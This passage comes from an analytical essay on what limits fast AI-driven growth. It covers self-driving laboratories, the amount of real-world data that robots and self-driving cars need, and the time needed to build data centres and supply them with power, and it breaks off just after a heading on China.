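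The experiment itself is harder to speed up. Self-driving laboratories try to speed it up by having robots carry out experiments while software decides what to try next. The University of Toronto has 50 of them, according to the Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026). *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, November 2026) reports that the University of Nottingham has developed one for new materials. Such laboratories can run day and night, but people still need to repair them, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests.

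Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who directs the Acceleration Consortium, said in 2023 that a self-driving laboratory takes years to build but is "like a Ferrari" once it runs (Ball, 2026, *Must Go Faster*). Three years into a seven-year grant, the consortium described itself as still in the build phase, but it had produced a company that finds new cooling fluids for data centres about 100 times faster than conventional methods.

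Suppose a robotic laboratory takes three years to build and then works 100 times as fast as people. A project that would take people ten years finishes in 3.1 years, including construction. But people would finish a two-year project before the laboratory was built. The laboratory is worth building if it can run many projects, which depends on how easily it can switch from one to another.

In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider switching to a new experiment the main bottleneck. They note that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures their engineers designed them for, and that a new experiment takes a great deal of manual engineering. Their AI system does this engineering itself. Given a scientific goal, it plans the layout of the room, builds a computer simulation of the equipment and develops the skills the robots need, trying each skill in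 simulation before using real machines. For one fine insertion task, cameras weren't precise enough, so the robot used force measurements to guide its movements.

In a test with real equipment, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. Bai and colleagues report that the robots worked through 19 stages and ran 96 small reactions under different conditions, heating them together for eight hours at 60 °C. Heating the reactions one after another would have taken 768 hours, or 32 days. Neither figure includes preparation.

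Much of that speed comes from putting 96 reactions on one plate, which a chemist could also do. The robots save handling time, and more robots could run more plates, but the reactions would still take eight hours unless somebody found a faster recipe. There is little evidence for the more important claim, that AI can set up unfamiliar experiments. People set the goals and approved the plans, and Bai and colleagues have not yet tested whether reusing the robots' skills reduces the engineering work.

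### Tests that could settle the dispute

A contest could show how much AI can still learn from existing data. The organisers would give AI systems only the measurements available on a certain date, then ask them to predict what later experiments had found. Protein scientists have held such contests since 1994, using structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and AlphaFold's accuracy in the 2020 contest convinced many of them. A contest on new chip materials would be more relevant to AI's own growth. If AI predicted most of the results correctly, a shortage of instruments would matter much less than people such as Reed suppose. Their case would be much stronger if AI did well only in fields with an archive like the Protein Data Bank.

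Researchers could record how long it takes to get reliable data on a question that needs new measurements. They might give an AI system and a team of engineers the same 20 unfamiliar experiments, with the same equipment, and time both. They would need to include time spent on repairs and failed attempts, because a quick start saves no time if the data are bad. If AI cut the set-up from months to days, most of the remaining time would be the experiment itself, which takes eight hours for quantum dots and could take many years for a drug meant to slow ageing.

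## How much real-world data physical skills require

Robots and self-driving cars have to learn how their movements change the world, mostly from recorded experience. If AI needs millions of hours of experience for each new physical job, robots will take over such jobs slowly even if software improves very fast. If it needs only a few hours, as people often do, collecting data will hardly delay robots. Self-driving cars offer a long record of how machines learn a physical skill.

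### Two decades of learning to drive

Developers improved self-driving software in repeated rounds. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and developers used the data recorded there to improve the software again. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, this took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed only a few hours because it could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, whereas developers could not safely put thousands of half-trained cars on city streets to find their mistakes.

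By June 2026, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 180, or 82 per cent fewer. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the estimate for human drivers is about 58, and Waymo's cars had about 3.

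The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, studied an earlier, smaller part of this record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that this is 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had, although Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin.

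These figures mostly cover city streets. The cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a Californian freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said nobody was hurt. It had already paused freeway rides once that year, after similar incidents in May, and its corrections had not solved the problem.

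Hundreds of millions of miles had therefore made the cars much safer than human drivers in ordinary city traffic, but they still could not reliably handle a closed freeway. In Davidson's terms, the problem looks more like a shortage of coverage than of quantity. Suppose a car meets a particular kind of closure once in a million miles. The Waymo fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, would meet about four a week and need almost five years to collect 1,000 examples. If 100 examples were enough for the software to learn from, collecting them would take about six months. Engineers could shorten both times by staging closures on a test track.

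### Twenty hours of practice

A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer. At 20 miles an hour, that is 400 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven nearly 700,000 times as far.

This ratio greatly exaggerates how much better people are at learning. A 16-year-old has already spent about 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and learning what other people are likely to do. At the same average speed, Waymo's cars have driven for about 14 million hours, which is only about 150 times as long. New drivers also crash far more often than experienced ones, so 20 hours doesn't make a teenager as safe as Waymo's cars. Most of Waymo's miles come from running a taxi service, and nobody knows how many of them the software needed. Whatever the number, Waymo can copy the trained software to every car it builds, while every teenager has to learn to drive from the beginning.

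Even a car that learned as fast as a teenager would have to drive millions of miles before anyone could be confident that it was safe. If a car goes *n* miles without a certain kind of crash, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its true crash rate is below about

3 / *n*.

Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A new self-driving system would need to drive about 14 million miles (3 / 0.21) without such a crash to show that it was safer. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in less than four weeks, but 100 test cars each driving 1,000 miles a week would take nearly three years. A better learning algorithm would not reduce the number of miles needed. Near misses could provide some of the evidence sooner because they are more common than crashes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing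 software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

### Where robots get their data

Developers of household and factory robots can collect data with less risk than developers of self-driving cars, because a robot that drops a shirt does less harm than a car that hits somebody. But they started with much less data, since robots had no archive comparable to the internet text that language models could learn from, as Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out. One way to build an archive is remote operation, in which a person steers a robot while it records data from its cameras and joints. This produces data in exactly the form the robot needs, but each hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the person's time.

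It's much cheaper to record people using their own hands. They can wear head-mounted cameras or use handheld grippers that contain sensors, in thousands of homes and workplaces. The largest collections now come from people. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the robotics company had 270,000 hours in November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 a week. By April 2026 the company had half a million hours, which it used to train the model described in *GEN-1*. In August Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person video, or about 170 years of waking life. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter Topic Queue, gives figures for the Chinese companies Xiaomi and JD. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model in *Open-HumanWAM* and have released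 its 50,000-hour collection of human video for anyone to use.

| Model | Hours recorded from people | Hours recorded from robots |
|---|---|---|
| DYNA-2 | over 1,000,000 | none before training on specific tasks |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | none before training on specific tasks |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 | over 10,000 |
| JD's JoyAI-RA 0.5 | over 53,000 | over 8,000 |
| Open-HumanWAM (largest mixed version) | 45,900 | 14,600 |

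Much raw video of people is useless for teaching robots physical skills. Ma and colleagues began with about 104,000 hours and kept 50,000, discarding stretches where the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped, or nobody was doing anything. Human and robot hands also move differently, and *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that this can limit what a robot learns from people even when the tracking is accurate.

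### What more data buys

Ma and colleagues measured how a robot's skill grows with the amount of human video used in training. They trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of it to predict the next frames and the hand movements. They then gave each model 50 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks on a simulated two-armed robot. On the same tabletop as in the demonstrations, the models succeeded 87 to 89 per cent of the time, however much video they were trained on. With different backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table heights, the success rate was 21.5 per cent for the model trained on 100 hours of video and 42.9 per cent for the one trained on 50,000.

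The results for changed scenes roughly fit

success rate = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(hours),

which means that every tenfold increase in video adds the same number of percentage points, here about 8. At that rate, getting from 43 to 90 per cent would take about six more tenfold increases, or 50 billion hours. That is roughly six hours of video from everyone on Earth.

A refined version of the model, trained on the same 50,000 hours of video, reached 68.9 per cent in changed scenes. By the formula, achieving that gain by adding video alone would take about 2,000 times as much. A version that also learned from robot recordings reached 84.6 per cent. Adding new tasks and places along with new hours improved the results faster than adding hours alone, and Generalist likewise found that quality and variety matter more than volume.

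Human video can also replace some robot data. In a test with unfamiliar backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of video did better with five robot demonstrations per task than a model trained without video did with 50. On real robots, with the tablecloth and lighting changed, training on the full 50,000 hours raised average success on four tasks from 2.5 to 67.5 per cent. The gain was much smaller when the robots attempted 20 tasks without any demonstrations. In that test, adding human video to 14,600 hours of robot recordings raised success from 20 to 30.5 per cent.

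Other groups have found similar trends. In *EgoScale* (2026), prediction errors fell by nearly the same amount with each doubling of the hours of data, from 1,000 to 20,000. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports that success on real robots rose with every addition of video up to 7,831 hours, but it tested only four tasks with 20 trials each. After 20 trials, a measured success rate near 50% is typically off by about 11 percentage points.

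DYNA-2 covers the widest range of data, from 1,000 to a million hours of video. Its average score on 14 tasks rose with each tenfold increase, from 20 per cent to 28, 45 and then 53, according to Topic Queue. Individual tasks can improve more suddenly. The model never turned a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours or less, but succeeded 90 per cent of the time with a million. A smooth rise in the average is therefore a poor guide to when a robot will learn a particular job. Dyna designed and scored these tests itself and has not released the model.

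Generalist reports much higher success on a few simple tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 averaged 99 per cent on these with about one hour of robot data per task, compared with 64 per cent for the previous model and 19 per cent for one with no earlier training. It fell short of 99 per cent on some other tasks. Generalist also improved its training methods, so the extra data can't account for the whole gain. One robot folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but by the 3/*n* rule its failure rate could still be as high as 3.5 per cent.

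Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes an August 2026 test of something closer to human learning. Robots tried ten short tasks, such as opening zips and jars. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, they succeeded 59 per cent of the time. With five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, they reached 83 per cent. The model had already been training for more than eight months, so like the teenager it was adding a little practice to a lot of earlier experience. This is good evidence that AI can learn some physical tasks from very little new data, but most jobs involve long sequences of such tasks. If each step succeeds 83 per cent of the time, a sequence of ten succeeds only about 16 per cent of the time unless the robot can correct its mistakes.

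Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, trained models to predict videos of people handling objects and scored the hands and the objects separately. As the training data grew from 300 to 30,000 hours, the models became good at predicting the hands but remained much worse at predicting what happened to the objects. In one example, the hands were almost exactly in the right place, but the sheet of paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout. A training method that concentrated on moving objects helped, but a large gap remained. Success rates can hide this weakness. A robot can tolerate poor predictions if it keeps looking at the sheet and correcting its grip, but they are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the model as a simulator.

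### Practising in simulation

An accurate simulator would let developers avoid collecting much of this data. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once and fail without breaking anything, and roboticists already train legged robots to walk this way. Handling objects is harder to simulate. Dong and colleagues note that contact, friction and bending are hard to simulate accurately, even when engineers adjust the simulator to match real measurements. Topic Queue reports that in a test called GAUGE, researchers compared three physics simulators with recorded real motion across 14 kinds of task, and none was accurate in all of them. The largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects. Friction also contributed to the failure of two of the three coding agents in ENPIRE when they moved from simulation to a real robot.

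Developers can instead train a model on video and use it as the simulator. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a model that learned from 44,000 hours of human video and can generate nearly 11 frames a second for as long as needed. This approach still requires real recordings and depends on the kind of prediction that Dong and colleagues found weak.

GEN-1.5 points to a less demanding use of simulation. Generalist recorded demonstrations in a simulator and showed them to the model, which then performed some of the tasks on a real robot, although it had never trained on simulated data. The demonstrations only had to convey the goal and the rough movement, because the model supplied the details from what it had learned with real objects.

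### Touch

A camera records where a hand moves but not how hard it presses. The two robot hands cited by Inference Magazine have 17 and 94 touch sensors. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, about 180 times as many as the robot hand with 94. These counts are a crude measure, because some robot fingertips use a small camera to photograph the inside of a soft skin as it deforms. One such camera can replace many separate sensors, but only for the patch of skin in its view.

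Ordinary video contains no direct measurements of pressure, so developers who want them for training have to record new data with sensors in gloves or grippers. Better artificial skin will require physical testing. Inference Magazine argues that simulation can't fully replace seeing how well a material survives a month of intense use. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding three projects to develop touch sensors.

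It's unclear how many jobs need better touch. A commenter on Inference Magazine's article argues that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so an AI that couldn't do the same would hardly count as a superintelligence. The argument is strong for tasks that remote operators can already do with the robot's existing hands, such as tidying a house. However, Generalist notes that remote operators work more slowly and less fluidly, partly because they can't feel what the robot is touching. AI might control the robot better than they do, but it would still lack that sense of touch.

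### How long a fleet needs

If *N* robots each record *h* useful hours a week, then

weeks needed = hours required / (*N* × *h*).

If each robot produced 100 useful hours of data a week, 100 robots would match the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist was collecting in late 2025. The table shows how long fleets of different sizes would take. With a tenfold gain in sample efficiency, 10 million hours would be as useful for training as 100 million hours without it.

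| Robots | 1 million hours | 100 million hours | 100 million hours, after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 years | 192 years | 19 years |
| 1,000 | 10 weeks | 19 years | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1 week | 1.9 years | 10 weeks |
| 100,000 | 17 hours | 10 weeks | 1 week |

Improving sample efficiency saves the most time when the fleet is small and fixed. If a fleet instead started with 1,000 robots and doubled every six months, as production of humanoids recently has, it would collect 100 million hours of data in about 2.4 years, because most of the data would come from robots built towards the end. A tenfold gain in sample efficiency would cut this to 11 months, saving about a year and a half, compared with 17 years for the fixed fleet.

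If Davidson's 1,000 workers recorded themselves on the job for four months, they would produce about 700,000 hours of data, more than Generalist had collected for all tasks by April 2026. Collecting enough hours may therefore be fairly easy for a common job. Recording forces and rare events would be harder, as would finding 1,000 people who can do a specialised job. Reed's objection that the first recordings may turn out to be the wrong kind would still apply.

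Developers might also use a tenfold gain to make robots more capable rather than to save time. In Ma and colleagues' changed scenes, it would add about 8 percentage points for the same amount of video. That may be enough to make a robot useful for sorting laundry, where someone can pick up a dropped sock, but not for work in which one failure in a thousand is dangerous.

### Giving people and AI the same robot

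A direct test would have AI systems and human beginners control the same robots, with the same cameras and touch sensors. Independent organisers would choose 50 unfamiliar jobs after developers had finished training the AI systems, then count the hours of practice each side needed to reach 99 per cent reliability. The jobs would have to include long ones, such as repairing a machine, as well as short ones, such as opening a jar.

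If the beginners also failed, the robot's hands or sensors would be the main obstacle, and more video would not help much. If they succeeded after an hour while AI needed 1,000 hours, the obstacle would be the way AI learns, which Davidson expects automated researchers to improve quickly. Repeating the test every year would show whether that improvement was happening. If AI already needed no more practice than the beginners, it would be hard to argue that a shortage of data would hold back robots for years.

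Outsiders could start with a smaller check on DYNA-2's results, because 27 of its 39 evaluation tasks come from a public dataset, according to Topic Queue. The full test would take longer, because by the 3/*n* rule, showing that a robot succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure. If each attempt is a one-hour repair, that is nearly two weeks of continuous work for one robot, or about a day for 12 robots.

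## How long data centres and their power supply take to build

Companies can now build even very large AI data centres in under two years, but getting electricity to them can take much longer. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, developers wait up to seven years for power, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. How fast AI infrastructure can grow therefore depends largely on whether developers can get power without relying on the grid.

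### From empty land to running chips

A developer first needs land and permits, which usually cover the building, its water use and the air pollution from its generators. At about the same time, it asks for a connection to the grid. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), the grid operator then simulates the network at its busiest, looks for lines and equipment the new site would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. If the developer accepts the price, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts work. The site also needs a substation, where transformers reduce the high voltage of long-distance power lines to a level the data centre can use.

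Meanwhile, builders can clear the land and put up the halls. Once a hall has a roof, workers install the cooling equipment, the racks of chips and the network cables, which typically takes about 150 days. Developers have good reason to bring in the chips last, because chips are expensive and lose value while unused. Operators then switch on large sites one building at a time.

Since the building and its power supply can proceed in parallel, the slower of the two decides the finish date:

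time to operation = the longer of (building time, power time).

Suppose a data centre's building takes 25 months: 6 for permits, 14 for construction and 5 for fitting out. The grid study takes 12 months, and the developer orders transformers only once it is finished. They take 48 months to arrive and 3 to install, so the power supply takes 63 months, and putting up the building twice as fast would not open the site any sooner. Ordering the transformers on the first day would cut the total to 51 months. If the developer could instead bring in its own generators within a year, the site would open after 25 months, and faster construction would then let it open sooner.

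### The largest sites

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to measure how long data centres take to build. According to its *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI (2025) reported that even sites that draw a gigawatt can take two years or less.

These figures mostly describe the building time in the formula above. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, so a developer may already have spent years arranging permits and power. Projects still waiting for electricity may not have broken ground, in which case they don't appear in the figures. Epoch AI then records when the site first shows signs of operation, though most of a large campus may still be unfinished, and when its total power capacity reaches a gigawatt.

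The table shows the sites that have held the record for computing capacity since September 2024, based on estimates by Epoch AI. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November 2026.

| Date | Site | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon and Anthropic) | 300,000 |
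| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| By late November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1,475,000 |

Up to May 2026, the record for computing capacity had doubled about every seven months and the record for power every ten. At those rates, capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold, which implies that computing per watt rises by about 43 per cent a year. This is close to the 40 per cent improvement in hardware efficiency that Epoch AI reports.

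In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 1 July. By late November its capacity was a third higher than that, though this doesn't show whether it reached 1.1 million on time. The seven-month trend, extended to late November, gives a record of about 1.4 million, so Colossus 2 was almost exactly on trend. New Carlisle remained the largest site by power.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, fell behind schedule. Its builders originally planned to finish it in 2026, when it would need 1.2 gigawatts, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Epoch AI had estimated that 600 megawatts would be running by 1 April, but a post by Oracle, which is developing the site with OpenAI, implied that only about half of that was operating on 22 April. Epoch AI moved its estimate for the 600 megawatts to late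 May and its estimate for the last two of the eight buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. It isn't clear whether those two buildings opened on time. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* lists Abilene as the leading data-centre project under construction in the state.

### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

The first Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the usual example of how fast a company can build a data centre. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, people had told the company that the job would take 24 months. It took 122 days, and xAI then doubled the number of chips to 200,000 in another 92. These two advertised periods add up to 214 days, about two months less than the 276 days on xAI's own timeline from the start of work in May 2024 to full size in February 2025.

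xAI also didn't start from empty land. It moved into a former factory of the appliance maker Electrolux, so it already had a roof. The 122 days are therefore best compared with the 150 that Epoch AI assumes for fitting out a finished building. On that comparison xAI was about a fifth faster than usual, which is impressive for 100,000 chips but much less astonishing than cutting a 24-month project to four months.

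The grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts when Colossus opened, according to Works in Progress. An H100 chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, but chips use only about 40 per cent of a typical AI data centre's power, so each one needs about 1.75 kilowatts in all. Eight megawatts would have run fewer than 5,000 of the 100,000 chips. xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a bigger grid connection, and intended to keep them as backup once the grid upgrades were finished. CSIS notes that the portable generators xAI rented cost far more to run than a large power plant.

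Other companies can copy this only while they can find empty factories and spare turbines. Horton (2026), who worked on energy policy for the British government, writes in *AI is going to run out of power* that portable turbines now take longer to get because demand from data centres has grown. Horton adds that the turbines are noisy and pollute the local air.

Colossus 2 is better evidence of what a company can do at today's scale. Epoch AI recorded no working capacity there in February 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and 560,000 in April 2026. Within 21 months of the February 2025 entry, it had become the world's largest site by computing capacity.

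### Queues for connections and equipment

The typical American power plant that connected to the grid in 2005 had waited less than 20 months. By 2023 the wait had grown to 55 months, according to Works in Progress. Power projects that opened in 2025 had taken a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to starting commercial operation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). Data centres queue separately from power plants, but the power plant queue delays them too because the grid needs new plants to supply them.

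Many of the projects in these queues will never be built. In October 2025, pending requests to connect data centres to the main Texas grid totalled 143.5 gigawatts, 1.7 times the grid's record peak demand. Some developers apply before they have any customers, and others apply in several places for the same project. Across American grids, applicants withdrew 72 per cent of the connection requests they had made since 2000.

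Each withdrawal can also delay the projects behind it, because the operator may have to repeat later studies that assumed the withdrawn project would pay for a new power line. One wind farm's bill for grid upgrades rose this way from $33.5 million to $99 million, after the farm had started operating. AI could probably speed up the studies. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, so that serious projects don't have to wait behind speculative ones.

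Equipment shortages take longer to fix. CSIS says builders can finish a gas power plant in as little as a year, but turbine manufacturers have so many orders that a plant ordered now is unlikely to run before 2030. According to Horton, waits of more than five years for large turbines were common by October 2026. Demand from data centres has also made gas plants more expensive (Powell, 2026). Waits for transformers have grown from 24–30 months to four or five years, according to Kennedy's *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026).

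A large transformer takes only about three months to make, as Binder pointed out, so manufacturers could clear the backlog by expanding. But they remember the last boom, when companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants to American grids between 2000 and 2005 and demand then collapsed. By 2005 the manufacturer ABB was closing facilities and cutting a tenth of the staff in its transformer business. Horton says manufacturers are investing in new factories again but are wary of expanding at full speed.

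The effect of labour shortages is harder to separate from other causes of delay. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that American utilities "got out of practice" during about 25 years in which demand hardly grew. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60 per cent of data-centre projects to take longer than the one to two years that companies hope for. Those deadlines are very ambitious, so a project that opened after 26 months would count as late even though it would still be fast for a site of its size.

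One widely quoted comparison makes the grid look further behind than it is. Power to American data centres has grown by 19 per cent a year since 2000 and grid capacity by only 2 per cent, according to an analysis by the insurance broker Howden that Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports. But data centres took only about 5 per cent of grid capacity in 2025. Growth of 19 per cent in that share requires

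0.19 × 5 ≈ 1 per cent

of the grid's capacity each year, about half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued, data centres would need all of the grid's growth by about 2030, leaving nothing for electric cars or new factories. The problem is serious, but data centres have not been outgrowing the grid tenfold in gigawatts. The new capacity also has to be in the right place. S&P Global points out that developers plan a disproportionate share of new data centres on some of the most crowded grids.

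### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Such measures are more likely where people already object, so the results don't represent communities in general. But in a national survey that summer, 61 per cent of adults opposed new data centres in their area, Arshad reports. New York has imposed a moratorium on new data centres. Texas has also paused approvals, though Industrial Info Resources presumes that the Texas pause will have little effect. According to Latitude Media, an earlier count by the firm Data Center Watch found that local opposition had delayed or blocked at least 16 projects, worth $64 billion.

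Much of the anger at data centres is about electricity bills. Researchers at Cornell University found that data centres on four American grids caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 and paid only 38 per cent of them. Other customers covered the remaining $5.1 billion. AI companies could afford to pay that too, since one large campus costs several times as much. Doing so would remove a good argument against data centres, but not the objections to noise or pollution.

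Opposition differs from the other delays because more workers and better planning can't overcome a refusal. Developers can still build elsewhere, and CSIS lists 29 states where it expects data-centre capacity to more than double, so a refusal in one county delays a developer by the time it takes to start again at another site. A national moratorium on sites above 20 megawatts, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, would stop much more construction.

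### Whether half of the capacity planned for 2026 was late

In June 2026 Kennedy wrote, without giving a source, that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for the year was "already facing delays or cancellations". The figure probably comes from an April Bloomberg article about imports of electrical equipment. Horton credits that article with a similar count, that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of campuses developers had planned for 2026 was under construction.

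Both versions count capacity that developers had said they would open in 2026. Kennedy's version combines delays and cancellations, so a site that opens three months late counts the same as one that never opens.

The two versions also don't quite agree. If only 4 gigawatts were under construction in April, developers had at most nine months to build the other 8. Almost nobody builds a large data centre from empty land that fast. Unless some of the planned capacity was going into existing buildings, as Colossus did, around two-thirds of it should have been late, so "nearly half" may be too low.

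Even two-thirds would mainly show that the plans were unrealistic, not that companies were building less. Kennedy also reports that US spending on data-centre construction was running at nearly four times the previous year's pace. Planned capacity can far exceed what is running. OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) that it had already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts of American capacity by 2029. At the time, only 0.3 gigawatts were running at its Stargate sites, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

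### Is electricity the limit?

CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity and says the largest cloud companies can't get enough to run the chips they already own. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI have made similar statements. In December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

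Both sides can accept that the queues are long. A rough calculation of the cost of avoiding them supports Epoch AI's position. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. If on-site generators make each megawatt-hour $50 more expensive than grid power, the extra cost is about $440 million a year. Epoch AI puts the cost of building Abilene, which is slightly larger, at $32 billion, or $6.4 billion a year if its chips and buildings lose their value over five years. The more expensive electricity would add about 7 per cent to that annual cost, and a company that waited years for cheaper power would lose far more in revenue.

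Solar panels and batteries are another way to avoid waiting for the grid. In a sunny place, panels average about a fifth of their maximum output, so supplying a steady gigawatt takes about 5 gigawatts of panels. At 10 cents a watt, these cost $500 million. Batteries to store 18 hours of power, at $100 per kilowatt-hour, cost another $1.8 billion. Even if land, wiring and installation quadrupled the total, it would come to $9.2 billion, less than a third of the cost of Abilene. But the panels would cover roughly 100 square kilometres, and long cloudy spells would still require backup power.

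The cheapest option may be for data centres to use the grid and switch off when it is busiest. CSIS says that the United States has effectively no spare capacity, while researchers at Duke University found room for nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand. These claims are compatible because CSIS counts the power available at the busiest times, when a gigawatt of solar panels counts as only about 130 megawatts of dependable supply. The Duke researchers assumed that new customers would cut their yearly use by 0.5 per cent, with the cuts made at those times. The cuts would last less than three hours on average, according to Mother Jones (2025).

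Three hours of batteries for a one-gigawatt site would cost about $300 million before installation, or 1 per cent of the cost of Abilene. The smaller cut in Ostrovsky's estimate, 0.25 per cent of yearly use for 76 gigawatts, equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year. If those hours all came during one cold spell, batteries to cover them at the one-gigawatt site would cost $2.2 billion. Shifting the computing work would be cheaper still, as CFR, another think tank, points out, because it requires no new equipment. A developer could pause a training run or send users' questions to a data centre in another region.

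Advisers to the US energy secretary concluded that flexible computing helps but doesn't remove the need for dependable power, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. In *The grid will fall short of AI's power needs*, Simon Irish (2026), who runs a nuclear reactor company and so has an interest in the answer, argues that no single option is fast, dependable and large enough. But Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* predicts that shortages of transformers and turbines will last for years, and therefore recommends flexible demand. Texas already lets new power plants connect early if they accept being switched off when the lines are full, and its connection queue moves faster than any other American grid's.

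Horton's objection to going off-grid is harder to answer. She accepts that solar panels and batteries could quickly supply a 100-megawatt site. But she argues that a one-gigawatt site needs its own high-voltage network, and therefore the same made-to-order transformers, which take five years or more to arrive however cheap solar panels are.

Yet several companies have built sites close to a gigawatt or larger in about two years. They may have got transformers in time by ordering early, paying more or taking over another customer's place in the queue. A rich company can do this, but the whole industry can't, because supplying one buyer sooner delays another. Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that shortages of power equipment had made the largest AI sites more expensive and influenced where companies built them, but had not stopped their growth. If AI's power use keeps doubling, AI companies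 will run out of other customers to outbid, and transformer production will then have to grow as fast as data centres do.

### Why growth can stay fast when most projects are late

A fixed delay postpones growth without slowing it, as in the example of the four-year data centres. A steady rate of cancellation doesn't slow it either. If companies plan to open 4 gigawatts of capacity this year, 8 the next and 16 the year after, but cancel half of each year's plans, they open 2, 4 and 8, so the capacity opened each year still doubles.

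Growth slows when the delays keep getting longer. If the average delay lengthens by *x* months for every month that passes, then

actual doubling time = planned doubling time / (1 − *x*).

If planned capacity doubles every ten months and delays lengthen by three months a year (*x* = 0.25), actual capacity doubles every 13.3 months. Once delays stop lengthening, growth returns to the planned rate, even if every project is still years late.

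This effect could be severe for transformers. If the wait for them grew by two years over four years, *x* is 0.5. If every large site had ordered its transformers at the last minute and waited its turn, companies' plans would have had to double every five months for the power record to double every ten months. More likely, the leading companies avoided much of the wait.

The record can also hide delays, because one site can break it even if every other site in the country is late. When Abilene fell behind, Colossus 2 could still keep the trend going. Total chip sales are a better guide to the whole industry, and the capacity sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. But if CSIS is right that some companies own chips they can't power, sales overstate how much computing capacity is running.

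### China has the power but not the chips

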